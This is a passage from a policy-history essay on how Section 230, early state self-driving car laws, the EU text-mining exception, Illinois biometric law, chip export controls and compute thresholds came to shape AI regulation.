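Justice Clarence Thomas raised a different objection in 2020, arguing that Congress wanted to overturn the Prodigy ruling but not to abolish the bookseller rule. He noted that Exon's part of the same act punished people who knowingly displayed obscene material to children, even if others had made it, and he doubted that Congress would have abolished similar liability without saying so. He has since complained that platforms treat their sites as their own speech when they want constitutional protection but disclaim responsibility when someone sues. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes that passage in support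 of a resolution urging repeal. Meta accuses Nevada's court of the opposite inconsistency, because the court treated design features as Meta's own choices when it denied protection under Section 230 but didn't treat them as protected speech under the First Amendment.

Cox's testimony is a weaker answer to Thomas. A website doesn't need to monitor anything to deal with a post that somebody has already reported. Cox says Congress wanted to protect "innocent third parties", which leaves open whether a company that ignores a clear warning is innocent. His reading is also narrower than *Zeran* in one respect. He told the Senate that a platform that reviews and edits a post loses protection unless it was trying to restrict objectionable material, whereas the *Zeran* judges listed altering content among the editorial functions that the law protects. Cox was speaking 25 years after the event and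 sits on the board of NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, yet he claims less protection for platforms than the courts allowed. The policy statements in the act, which praise a free market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", fit the broader reading better. The text supports either reading, and the members who voted for it probably never considered the question.

### Another early choice

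The European Union's E-Commerce Directive, adopted in 2000, protects a company that hosts other people's material as long as the company doesn't know the material is illegal and removes it promptly on finding out. This is close to the bookseller rule and to what Zeran asked for. The directive also bars governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything.

Section 230 excludes intellectual property, so Congress chose a similar arrangement for copyright in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Under that law, a site can generally avoid liability by removing a user's infringing material after the owner complains.

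| Rule | Can a host be liable once it knows? | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (1996) | No, for most claims | Exceptions for sex trafficking and intimate images, and narrower court rulings |
| US copyright rule (1998) | Yes, unless it removes the material | No major changes by Congress |
| EU directive (2000) | Yes, unless it removes the material promptly | Kept in the Digital Services Act of 2022, with many added duties |

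A notice rule gives hosts a reason to delete too much, as the *Zeran* judges predicted. Suppose a post earns a site a few cents and losing a lawsuit costs $10,000. Even if only one complaint in a hundred is valid, ignoring a complaint costs $100 on average, so the site saves money by removing every post that draws one. But a notice rule would have given someone in Zeran's position a way to make AOL act.

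The European rule lasted too. In 2022 the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, which kept the protection for hosts almost unchanged and added duties, including complaint systems and, for platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU, regular assessments of the risks they create. Both the narrow European protection and the broad American one have survived for more than two decades, so the breadth of Section 230 can't be the reason it lasted. The early choice seems to have mattered more for what legislators could add later. European law already required hosts to act on notices, and lawmakers could build on that duty, whereas American lawmakers have had to create exceptions one subject at a time.

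It's harder to say what American companies would have become under a notice rule. Facebook and YouTube operate under one in Europe, but they first grew large in the United States. Europe differs in languages, investment and market size, so its lack of comparable companies proves little about the directive. The Prodigy ruling might not have survived even without Section 230. In 1999 New York's highest court applied ordinary state defamation law in another case against Prodigy and held that the company was not the publisher of messages an impostor had sent and posted through its service. Judges might still have protected passive hosts, though probably state by state and without *Zeran*'s protection for services that ignore warnings.

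### Why it lasted

Section 230's wording helped the law survive but didn't determine how broad it would be. Its terms are general enough to cover services that didn't exist in 1996, and a sentence the conference committee added stops states from simply writing their own rule. But judges have used the same words both to dismiss nearly every claim over users' posts and to let lawsuits over endless scrolling proceed. Courts made the law broad, above all in *Zeran*, and they are now narrowing it.

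For roughly the first twenty years, Congress left Section 230 alone because few voters or politicians knew about it. Since then, the law has survived more because of deadlock than because of its supporters. The sex-trafficking exception passed easily because it united both parties, even though it cut back a protection that the industry valued. Broader bills have failed while their supporters have wanted opposite changes. Even in an ordinary Congress, any single clause is unlikely to be repealed because a bill can be blocked at many stages, though these obstacles wouldn't stop a Congress that agreed on a replacement.

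The effect of reliance on the law is harder to separate from the effect of deadlock in Congress. The House committee's leaders blamed lobbying by large technology companies for the earlier bills' failure, and fear of breaking services that people use may explain the senators' caution about full repeal. But thirty years of reliance and 1,700 cases haven't stopped judges in Nevada, Massachusetts and California from letting claims proceed that companies believed the law would block.

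## The first state laws on self-driving cars

Section 230 is a single federal law, but several states legislated separately on self-driving cars, which makes comparison possible. Nevada, Florida, California and Texas passed their laws between 2011 and 2017, when few voters had seen such a car. Debate grew in all four states in the 2020s, as driverless taxis and trucks reached public roads.

### Google asks Nevada for a law

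In 2010 Google disclosed that it had been testing self-driving cars on Californian roads. Markoff's *Google Lobbies Nevada To Allow Driverless Cars* (2011), a *New York Times* article, reports that the cars had covered more than 140,000 miles with a driver ready to take over. It was unclear whether a car could legally drive itself. Pritchard's *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars* (2014) calls the cars "almost certainly illegal". The legal scholar Ryan Calo argued the opposite in *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars* because he knew of no law against them.

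Pritchard traces the Nevada law to a conversation at a Las Vegas trade show in January 2011. David Goldwater, a former state legislator who had become a lobbyist, met Anthony Levandowski, one of the leaders of Google's self-driving car project. Goldwater advised Google to start in Nevada, where legislators preferred light regulation, and to leave California's rougher politics for later. Google hired him. Companies rarely ask for regulation, but Google wanted a law in place before a bad accident could prompt legislators to pass one that might set the technology back by years.

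The Assembly's transportation committee introduced the bill, AB 511, on 28 March. It combined Google's proposal with an unrelated one from General Motors on parking for electric cars. At the hearing on 7 April, Goldwater asked members to imagine a car that would drop them at the door and then park itself, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2011). He said "getting the law ahead of technology" would attract manufacturers, but he wouldn't promise that any would come. One member said he would rather have KITT, the talking car from the television series *Knight Rider*. Nobody spoke against the bill, and the only supporter to speak from the floor represented the City of Reno and talked mainly about green energy.

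A week later the committee approved AB 511 without debate. The meeting covered five bills in 38 minutes, and the Nevada Legislature's minutes show that members spent most of that time on train horns. The Assembly passed AB 511 by 36 votes to 6 on 30 May. On 6 June the Senate declared it an emergency measure, amended it and passed it by 20 to 1, according to the bill's official history, the Nevada Legislature's *AB511* (2011). The governor signed it ten days later. Pritchard writes that the bill moved too quickly for its most likely opponents, the carmakers, to influence it.

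The act defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses "artificial intelligence, sensors and global positioning system coordinates" to drive itself without a person's active intervention. It defined artificial intelligence as using computers "to enable a machine to duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". Calo called the bill's definition of an autonomous vehicle unclear and even circular, and said it might cover a self-parking Lexus. Taken literally, it would also have excluded cars that navigated without satellite positioning. Google's cars used satellite positioning and detailed maps, so the wording suited their design, as Callander's account of early firms would predict.

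Nevada's legislators decided little more than that self-driving cars could use the state's roads. They told the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write the rules on safety, insurance and testing areas, and to create a special endorsement for driving licences. Bruce Breslow, who ran the department, was enthusiastic. He shelved other projects and moved money around to avoid asking for the $200,000 the work required.

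Breslow's staff had a few months to regulate a technology they didn't know. Google sent a lawyer, David Estrada, to the drafting meetings, and Breslow said Estrada's suggestions made the rules much shorter and less onerous. Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar at Stanford, saw Google's representatives, rather than the department's staff, respond to the carmakers' suggestions. "It wasn't always clear who was leading," he told Pritchard. This is close to Culpepper's quiet politics, in which businesses gain influence because officials depend on their expertise. These accounts are unusually direct evidence of who shaped the text, although Breslow also wanted the cars on the road.

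### How quiet was it?

AB 511 seems to have received more news coverage before it passed than the liability clause in the 1996 telecommunications act did. Nevada's public radio station, KNPR, covered it in April in *Hate Nevada drivers?* (2011). On 11 May, nearly three weeks before the Assembly's vote, Markoff reported that Google was "quietly lobbying" for the bill. The ABA Journal, a magazine for American lawyers, picked up the story in *Google Lobbies Nevada for Laws to Allow Self-Driving Cars*.

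Most of this coverage treated the bill as a curiosity. The radio station joked about how badly Nevadans drive. Markoff's second paragraph was about a companion bill, which also passed, that would let people text in a self-driving car. Popular Science's *Nevada Is the First State to Pass Driverless Car Legislation* (2011) reported that the Department of Transportation would write the rules. That was true of the bill as introduced, but the final act gave the job to the DMV.

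AB 511 counts as a quiet-period rule, though a less obscure one than Section 230. Markoff wrote that the two bills had received little attention outside Nevada's Capitol, and no critic came to the April hearing. But Calo guessed that an earlier *New York Times* story about Google's cars had prompted the bill, because the legislature had posted a copy of the story among its exhibits. A count of news stories would therefore make AB 511 look fairly prominent.

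### Nevada rewrites its own law

Nevada's legislators amended the act in 2013 and again in 2017, according to the notes in the current law, the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 482A*. In 2013 they removed the wording about artificial intelligence and satellite positioning from the definition of an autonomous vehicle. They also required anyone testing one to have $5 million in insurance or security and a human operator seated where they could take over at once. The changes protected carmakers from lawsuits over defects caused when another company converted their cars.

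In 2017 the legislature passed a larger revision, AB 69, by 36 votes to 6 in the Assembly and 21 to 0 in the Senate, according to Open States (2017). It adopted a scale from SAE International, an engineering body, that runs from level 0, where a person does all the driving, to level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. Cars at levels 4 and 5 no longer needed a human operator if they could stop safely when the system failed. AB 69 also required companies to report test crashes that injured anyone or caused more than $750 of damage, as the history notes show. The 2011 definition of artificial intelligence was gone by 2019.

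Nevada's 2017 revision, AB 69, weakened the DMV's authority over self-driving cars but did not remove it. The 2011 law, AB 511, had ordered the department to write rules. AB 69 made those rules optional and prohibited the department from adding requirements beyond those in the statute. It also barred cities and counties from imposing taxes, fees or requirements on self-driving cars. That ban, which was not in AB 511, is now central to Nevada's approach.

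Legislators also set AB 511's parking privileges for electric cars to expire on 1 January 2018, but put no expiry date on its self-driving provisions. Keeping the parking privileges would therefore require another vote, while the self-driving provisions would stay in force unless legislators voted to repeal them.

### Florida and California

In 2012, Florida's legislators found that the state did "not prohibit or specifically regulate" self-driving technology and then expressly authorised it (Florida Legislature, *CS/HB 1207*). A person had to be in the car during tests (Florida Senate, *Vehicles with Autonomous Technology*, 2012).

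Florida's requirement for a backup driver lasted four years. Jeff Brandes, who had sponsored the 2012 bill, wrote a new one in 2016 while working with Audi and Google. The new bill removed the requirement and allowed the cars to be used for more than testing, and both bills passed unanimously, according to the business magazine Florida Trend. Florida became the first state to allow fully autonomous cars on public roads with nobody behind the wheel, according to the Florida Justice Association Journal (2017). The current statute (*Fla. Stat. 316.85*, published by Public.Law) also stops local governments from taxing or regulating the cars.

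California's bill met more resistance. Google approached Alex Padilla, a state senator with an engineering degree, in January 2012, and he later said that Nevada's law had helped him persuade colleagues to act. Carmakers objected that they could be liable when Google's equipment failed on one of their cars. Trial lawyers successfully lobbied to keep that liability, so carmakers did not get the protection that Nevada gave them a year later.

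Howard Posner, who analysed the bill for an Assembly committee, thought legislators shouldn't yet authorise cars with no human present. He told Pritchard that Padilla wouldn't remove the provision allowing them, which Posner took to mean that Google wouldn't. Padilla said his own office made the decisions. Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill at Google's headquarters in September 2012.

California's 2012 act made the state's DMV responsible for safety rules for self-driving cars. NCHRP's *Legal Landscape*, a 2018 review of state laws, describes how the department's position changed. Rules for testing took effect in September 2014 and required a trained driver in the seat. In December 2015 the department published draft rules for public use that still required a driver. After workshops with manufacturers, disability groups and consumer advocates, it dropped that requirement in a new draft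 in September 2016, which had separate permits for testing and for public use, with and without a driver. The department made these changes under the existing act, so the legislature did not have to amend it.

The permit system allowed the DMV to act after a serious crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that its cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide.

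Police in California had struggled to deal with traffic violations by cars that had no driver to ticket. Under a 2024 state law, from July 2026 officers can issue a notice to the company, and emergency services can direct companies to keep their cars out of an area. The law left control of permits with the state. San Francisco's officials had opposed the expansion of paid robotaxi services in 2023 but had no power to stop it, and a 2024 bill to give cities more control failed.

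### Texas adds a permit

In 2017, Texas passed an act that let companies run cars with nobody inside if the cars could obey traffic laws, carried insurance and had a recording device. Companies didn't need a permit specifically for self-driving. The act also barred cities from making their own rules for these cars.

Texas changed the first of these choices after eight years. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires commercial operators of driverless vehicles to get an authorisation from the state's DMV, which can restrict, suspend or revoke it. The law took effect in late May 2026, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Residents can now complain to the DMV online.

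That spring a driverless taxi from Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, tried to go the wrong way in a Houston car-pool lane. Another drove into floodwater in San Antonio. Legislators had passed the bill before either incident, so neither could have prompted it.

The difference from California shows how much the design of the first laws mattered. California's DMV could suspend Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash because it had been issuing permits for years. Texas had no such permit to suspend in 2023 and took two more years to pass a law creating one, which came into force nearly a year later.

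| State | Rewritten | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Definitions, the need for a human operator, the department's power to add rules | The cars are legal, and the DMV is in charge |
| Florida | The need for a driver | The cars are legal under the statute itself |
| California | Rules on drivers, and how police handle violations | The DMV issues permits, and cities have little say |
| Texas | Operation without a special permit | The state decides, and cities may not add rules |

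### How the laws spread

By November 2017, 21 states had passed laws on self-driving vehicles, according to Stinnesbeck's *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). By June 2018, the number was 29, according to NCHRP.

*The Future of AI Is in the States* (Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) uses a database of state laws from 2010 to 2023 to record which states had legislated on six topics, including insurance, testing and privacy. Eighteen states had authorised testing on public roads, but only five had addressed the privacy of the data that vehicles collect. Northeastern states were the most cautious, while southern ones such as Texas and Florida were more permissive. The study doesn't test what caused these differences. States added these laws to older rules about driving, radio signals and equipment, some of which could also restrict the cars.

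*Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy* (2024) used interviews and an analysis of pairs of states to study how the laws spread. This kind of analysis usually matches each state with others it might copy, then tests what makes it more likely to move towards their policies. The study found substantial evidence that states learned from one another, with help from intergovernmental organisations and private companies.

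When states adopt similar rules, it can be hard to tell whether they learned from one another or were lobbied by the same company. Nevada's first regulation, *R084 11A*, lists driver aids that don't make a car autonomous, including "traffic jam and queuing assistance". Florida's 2012 act has a similar list that ends with "traffic jam and queuing assistant". Florida's finding that the state did not "prohibit or specifically regulate" the technology appeared almost word for word in California's act five months later. Drafters may have copied one another or started from text that the same lobbyists supplied.

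Competition between states also had an effect. Pritchard suggests that nobody in California's government wanted a flagship company to move jobs out of the state. Nevada's law therefore led California's legislators to think they might lose Google jobs, even though the company had kept testing in California.

### Congress leaves the states in charge

The states' laws also lasted because Congress didn't replace them. The federal government has traditionally regulated how companies design vehicles, while states have licensed drivers. Buckley, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* that this division is less clear when the vehicle does the driving.

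In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, and senators introduced a similar bill, the AV START Act. Both would have stopped states from regulating some aspects of self-driving vehicles. The Senate never voted on its bill, and both bills expired when that Congress ended. By then many states had laws of their own, and any later federal bill would have had to displace them. This is a smaller version of the dispute over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws.

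Federal regulators became more active after the cars began causing visible problems. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles in 2026 and suspended its freeway service after some drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. In July, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) announced plans for standards on how self-driving cars behave, with tests to measure that behavior. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

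The agency is also loosening other rules. In June it proposed to stop requiring manual brake pedals in driverless vehicles, which would help Tesla launch a taxi without traditional controls. So far, greater attention has led federal officials to regulate how the cars behave while making it easier to build them. A final federal standard could weaken the states' position, because a state generally can't keep a different standard on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. Stopping for a school bus has always been a matter of state traffic law, so the two levels of government may disagree about how far a federal standard would override state rules.

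### The fight over trucks

Driverless trucks have drawn the most organised opposition, because they threaten the jobs of drivers who have a strong union. But no truckers' representative was at the 2011 Nevada hearing to respond when Goldwater asked legislators to imagine sharing the road with trucks that removed human error.

Fourteen years later, the Teamsters union backed Senate Bill 395, which would have required a human operator in commercial self-driving vehicles weighing more than 26,000 pounds. The union urged members of the Assembly to resist "Big Tech lobbyists" (Teamsters, 2025). Nevada's Senate passed the bill 14 to 7 (Open States, 2025), but it died in the Assembly. The bill would have amended the existing chapter and expired in 2035 (Nevada Legislature, *SB395*, 2025). Even the union's allies were trying to add an exception to the old law rather than repeal it.

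In 2023, California's legislature passed a bill to require human safety drivers in self-driving heavy trucks for at least five years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that the existing framework "presently and sufficiently governs" the technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). That framework grew out of the 2012 act. Google had asked for regulation eleven years before the veto, and the existing rules gave Newsom a reason to refuse additional ones.

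Newsom vetoed a second truck bill in 2024, and its sponsor proposed a narrower version in 2025 that would allow some driverless trucks, according to CCJ's *California lawmaker makes third attempt to limit driverless truck operations in state* (2025). In August 2026 the Teamsters' California branch sued the DMV over its new regulations, as *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026) reports.

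Unions have done better where developers needed a new law. In the first months of 2026, labour groups blocked proposals that would have benefited developers in at least eight states, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026). Unions only had to stop bills in those states, while in Nevada and California they had to get one passed. In both situations the side that needed a new law lost, as we would expect if veto points favour whoever wants to stop a bill. The states differ in other ways, and the blocked proposals are little guide to how many others passed, but unions don't seem to have been weak in California, where the legislature twice gave them what they wanted.

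### Revision within an early frame

The changes to these laws look more like ordinary revision than lock-in in Pierson's narrow sense, which applies only when a choice is very hard to reverse. Nevada dropped its original definition within two years, Florida removed its driver requirement in four, and Texas replaced automatic permission with an authorisation requirement even though companies were already operating there. None of these revisions seems to have been difficult. Most of the early changes favoured the industry, so the safeguards proved less durable than the permission to operate.

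The basic framework of the early laws has lasted in all four states. The cars remain legal, state officials rather than cities set the conditions, and the motor vehicle department has kept or gained the central role. Increasing returns may explain part of this, since companies have invested in services that depend on legal access, and carmakers that worried about Google's early bills later wanted laws of their own. The age of the laws doesn't help much in choosing between explanations, because Texas, which has the newest of the four, changed its basic approach the most but also started with the fewest controls.

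California's experience suggests that the framework set by the early laws may be easy to change. The legislature passed both truck bills, and either would have required a human in the cab of every heavy self-driving truck if Governor Newsom had signed it. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor won't be bound by his vetoes.

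## Older provisions that came to govern AI

Nevada's legislators knew they were regulating self-driving cars. Other rules that now apply to AI came from lawmakers who were thinking mainly about something else, such as fingerprint payments in grocery stores. Courts, regulators and later legislators found wording or powers in these rules that they could use to govern AI.

### Copyright and text mining in Europe

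The EU's main rule on training AI with copyrighted material comes from the Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market, adopted in April 2019. Most of the public argument was about other parts. Tens of thousands of people marched against Article 17, which made platforms responsible for copyrighted material that users upload, and Article 15 gave press publishers a disputed new right over online use of their articles. Articles 3 and 4 covered text and data mining, in which software analyses large collections of material to find patterns. Margoni and Kretschmer (2022), in *A Deeper Look into the EU Text and Data Mining Exceptions*, write that these two attracted "far less attention" during drafting. Article 4 was added late, after a proposal from the Dutch delegation.

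Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions copy works to mine them. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access to the works do so for any purpose, unless the rightholders have opted out by reserving their rights.

The public paid little attention to the text and data mining clause, but organised interests watched it closely. In April 2018, 23 organisations, including universities, technology companies and libraries, sent the Commission an open letter, EARE's *Maximising the benefits of artificial intelligence through future-proof rules* (2018). A similar appeal, DigitalEurope's *Europe needs to adopt a broad and mandatory Text and Data Mining* (2018), followed during the final negotiations. In January 2019 campaigners warned that limiting the exception to research organisations could hold back European AI, according to CREATe's *European research orgs. call for mandatory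 TDM exception* (2019). The final directive did let companies mine text and data, subject to the opt-out.

The directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, such as patterns or trends. A few months before ChatGPT appeared, Margoni and Kretschmer warned that this definition covered most modern AI. They argued that nobody should need an exception to extract facts from a work, and that by creating one the EU had implied that AI developers need permission.

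The Commission applied the definition to generative AI on 31 March 2023, in an answer to a member of the European Parliament who had asked about AI-generated art. Le Meur (2023) reported the answer to a group designing technical opt-out signals. SAA, which represents authors' societies, objected that this reading was an obstacle to the healthy development of AI and the creative sector.

The EU's AI Act built on the clause in 2024. Lawmakers added the copyright duties in the final stage of negotiations, according to *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025), an opinion by the European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars. Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market must have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4. Previously, rightholders had to go to court if a company ignored their opt-out, but now the Commission's AI Office also supervises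 compliance. Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice have promised to use web crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what crawlers may visit, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026).

People who followed the directive disagree about whether its drafters expected this. Communia's *Policy paper #15 on using copyrighted works for teaching the machine* calls machine learning "exactly the type of use that was foreseen". The European Copyright Society thinks nobody could have fully anticipated generative AI. The 2018 letters support Communia's view on machine learning in general, but the letter writers were hardly thinking of chatbots that compete with the newspapers they were trained on.

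Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who had helped shape the 2019 directive, argued in a 2025 draft report that Article 4 did not cover the training of generative AI. Paul Keller points out in *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* (Open Future, 2025) that Voss then recommended an exception with the same two conditions as Article 4, lawful access and an opt-out. Communia (2026) notes that the compromise text dropped Voss's claim and referred only to "ambiguities". Parliament adopted the compromise text, which has no legal force, in March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Brussels Signal, 2026).

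In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI, holding that the exception did not cover song lyrics that a model had memorised. The EU's highest court has yet to rule on generative AI. Its first case is a Hungarian publisher's suit against Google, in which Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his advice on 3 November 2026. He thought the questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He added for completeness that Article 4 generally permits training (Court of Justice of the EU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). The judges don't have to follow him, and he called some of his views on the hypothetical questions provisional.

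Article 4 therefore remains in force. Its application to AI training is widely accepted but not finally settled. The Commission is reviewing the directive and studying a central register of opt-outs. It also ran a consultation on copyright and AI that closed on the day Szpunar gave his opinion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

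### Face recognition in Illinois

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008 as a standalone bill, Senate Bill 2400. Pay By Touch, a company that let grocery shoppers pay by fingerprint, had gone bankrupt, and legislators worried about what would happen to its customers' data. The act requires private companies to get written consent before they collect a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a "scan of hand or face geometry". People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over an intentional or reckless one.

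The evidence that the act passed quietly is indirect. Both chambers approved it unanimously, and hardly anyone sued under it for seven years. Its findings still describe most people as "weary" of biometrics, presumably a mistake for "wary." But a popular bill can also pass unanimously, and the bankruptcy had given legislators a visible problem to solve.

Lawyers first applied the act to AI in 2015, when they sued Facebook and the photo service Shutterfly over software that recognised faces in uploaded pictures. Companies argued that the act excluded photographs and covered only scans made in person. Judges rejected this early in the cases because the act does not specify how a company must obtain face geometry. In 2016 Terry Link, the state senator who had sponsored the act, proposed limiting it to scans made in person, but shelved the proposal after privacy groups objected. Facebook eventually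 settled for $650 million. In 2022 Clearview AI, which had built a face search engine from billions of pictures on the web, agreed to stop selling its service to most private companies anywhere in the United States.

Most of the lawsuits have been about fingerprint clocks at work. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against the restaurant chain White Castle, holding that a company breaks the law again with every scan. An employee who clocks in and out 250 days a year for five years makes 2,500 scans, so at $1,000 each the company could owe that employee $2.5 million. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion in total. The judges noted that courts could award less and suggested that the legislature look at the problem.

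In August 2024, the governor signed a bill that limited each person to a single recovery for repeated scans by the same method, which would cut the employee's claim to $1,000. The bill also confirmed that people can consent electronically. It left the consent requirement and the right to sue in place, and both are still law.

Not every attempt to extend the act succeeded. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man who did not use Facebook sued because its software had analysed his face in friends' photographs. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Meta because the numerical signature the software made from his face could not identify him.

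Texas has had a similar law since 2009, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The office first sued under it in 2022, over Meta's use of face recognition, and Meta settled for $1.4 billion two years later. The comparison suggests that a neglected law comes into use sooner when many people can enforce it, although two states are too few to establish that. In 2025 Texas legislators exempted the training of AI models from the law unless the system is used to identify particular people.

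### Export controls on chips

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. It replaced a law that had lapsed in 2001, after which presidents had used emergency powers to keep the old export regulations in force.

The bill was prominent, but reporters interested in its technology provisions had other subjects to follow, including tougher reviews of foreign investment and a dispute over penalties for the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. Congress did not hide the reform, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee had worked on as a separate bill. Export lawyers and exporters knew about it, but the subject was too technical for most voters.

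The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the executive branch to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that needed controls. In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked for comments on a list that included AI, and in January 2020 it restricted exports of one narrow type of software that uses neural networks to analyse satellite images. The list never led to broad controls on AI software.

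The department had much more effect when it turned to hardware. In October 2022 it used the act's general powers to restrict sales to China of advanced chips that met two tests. First, a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to reach 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 624 × 8 = 4,992. Second, the chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, which the A100 also did. Nvidia then sold China the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, so the department dropped the data-exchange test in 2023.

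Officials could act quickly because the 2018 act exempts most export rules from the usual requirement to take public comments first. Parts of the 2022 rule took effect on the day the department released it. Congress had created this power without deciding anything about AI chips, and administrations have since used it both to tighten and to loosen controls on them. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, and by August it was granting them in return for a share of the revenue. The deal went ahead although critics pointed to a clause in the 2018 act that bars fees for export licences.

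The 2018 act is still in force and is the basis of the chip controls, though President Biden could probably have restricted the chips under emergency powers instead. Presidents had run export controls without a permanent law for seventeen years. The act gave the controls a firmer legal footing and meant he didn't have to declare an emergency to impose them.

### A definition of AI

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal research on AI, also became law inside a defence bill. President Trump vetoed that bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021. The argument was about Section 230 and the renaming of military bases, and little of it concerned the AI provisions, still less their definitions. The House science committee's leaders had, however, introduced the initiative openly as a separate bill in March 2020.

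The act defines AI as "a machine-based system that can, for a given set of human-defined objectives", make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Most of that wording comes from principles that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2019.

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI used the definition by citing the statute, which still contains it. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed his own, which told officials to find and undo what they had done under Biden's but cited the same definition. An order on AI education that April also cited it, as did the moratorium on state AI laws that the House passed in 2025.

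The wording has not replaced other definitions of AI. The 2018 defence act that included the export reform contains a different, five-part definition, which the White House used in rules on how agencies may use AI. Federal officials therefore work with two definitions, depending on which document earlier officials copied. The OECD revised its own definition in November 2023, removing "human-defined" and adding "content" to the list of outputs. The EU, Colorado and California adopted wording close to the revised version, while the federal statute still has the 2019 text.

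This has mattered little so far because an executive order that tells agencies to write plans works much the same under either definition. It could matter more in a law that imposes fines or blocks state rules. A company might argue that a system that writes poems doesn't make "predictions, recommendations or decisions", and a court would have to settle a question that didn't need an answer in 2020.

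### A threshold that outlived its order

Biden's order also required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The legal basis for this requirement was another old provision, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government collect information from industry for national defence.

A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second and is busy 40% of the time during training would need about 2.9 million days to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. A company with 25,000 such chips would need about 116 days. No model known in October 2023 had used that much computing, so the order applied only to the next generation of models.

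Biden signed the order at a White House ceremony, and news organisations around the world covered it, so this was not a rule made with little public attention in the usual sense. Probably only specialists argued over the number itself, but they did so in public.

The rule lasted less than fifteen months. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reporting routine, but Trump revoked the order before the department finished the regulation. The threshold continued to appear in other documents.

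| Where the 10^26 threshold appeared | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoed the bill |
| Federal export rule on model weights, January 2025 | The Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May 2025 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Signed, with effect from January 2027 |

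When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that used the same computing threshold. The threshold outlasted the 2023 executive order because others had copied it. The order therefore still affects state law, although companies no longer have to file the federal reports it required.

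The threshold also covers more models each year as computing gets cheaper, up from no known models in 2023. California's legislators anticipated this in SB 53, which requires a state agency to review the definitions annually and recommend changes.

### Why drafters reuse old wording

Legislators copy a definition or a threshold partly because somebody has already negotiated it. Changing the 10^26 threshold would reopen an argument about which companies a bill covers, and keeping it lets companies that operate in several states classify their models once. That benefit grows as more states use the same number, as increasing returns would predict, but the OECD definition shows that drafters will abandon old wording when a newer version is just as easy to use.

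Legal powers are easier to reuse than wording because nobody has to pass another law. The Commerce Department restricted chips under an act already in force, and Facebook's users could sue under an existing law. Broad terms also help. "Face geometry" could cover software that hardly existed in 2008. Narrower language has excluded AI, as in patent law, where Congress in 2011 defined an inventor as "the individual" who invented something. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that an individual has to be a human being, after the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to name his AI system as the inventor on two patent applications.

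These provisions can't show how often old clauses come to govern AI, because they stand out only in hindsight. In 2021, for example, the Texas biometric law would have seemed to have no practical effect.

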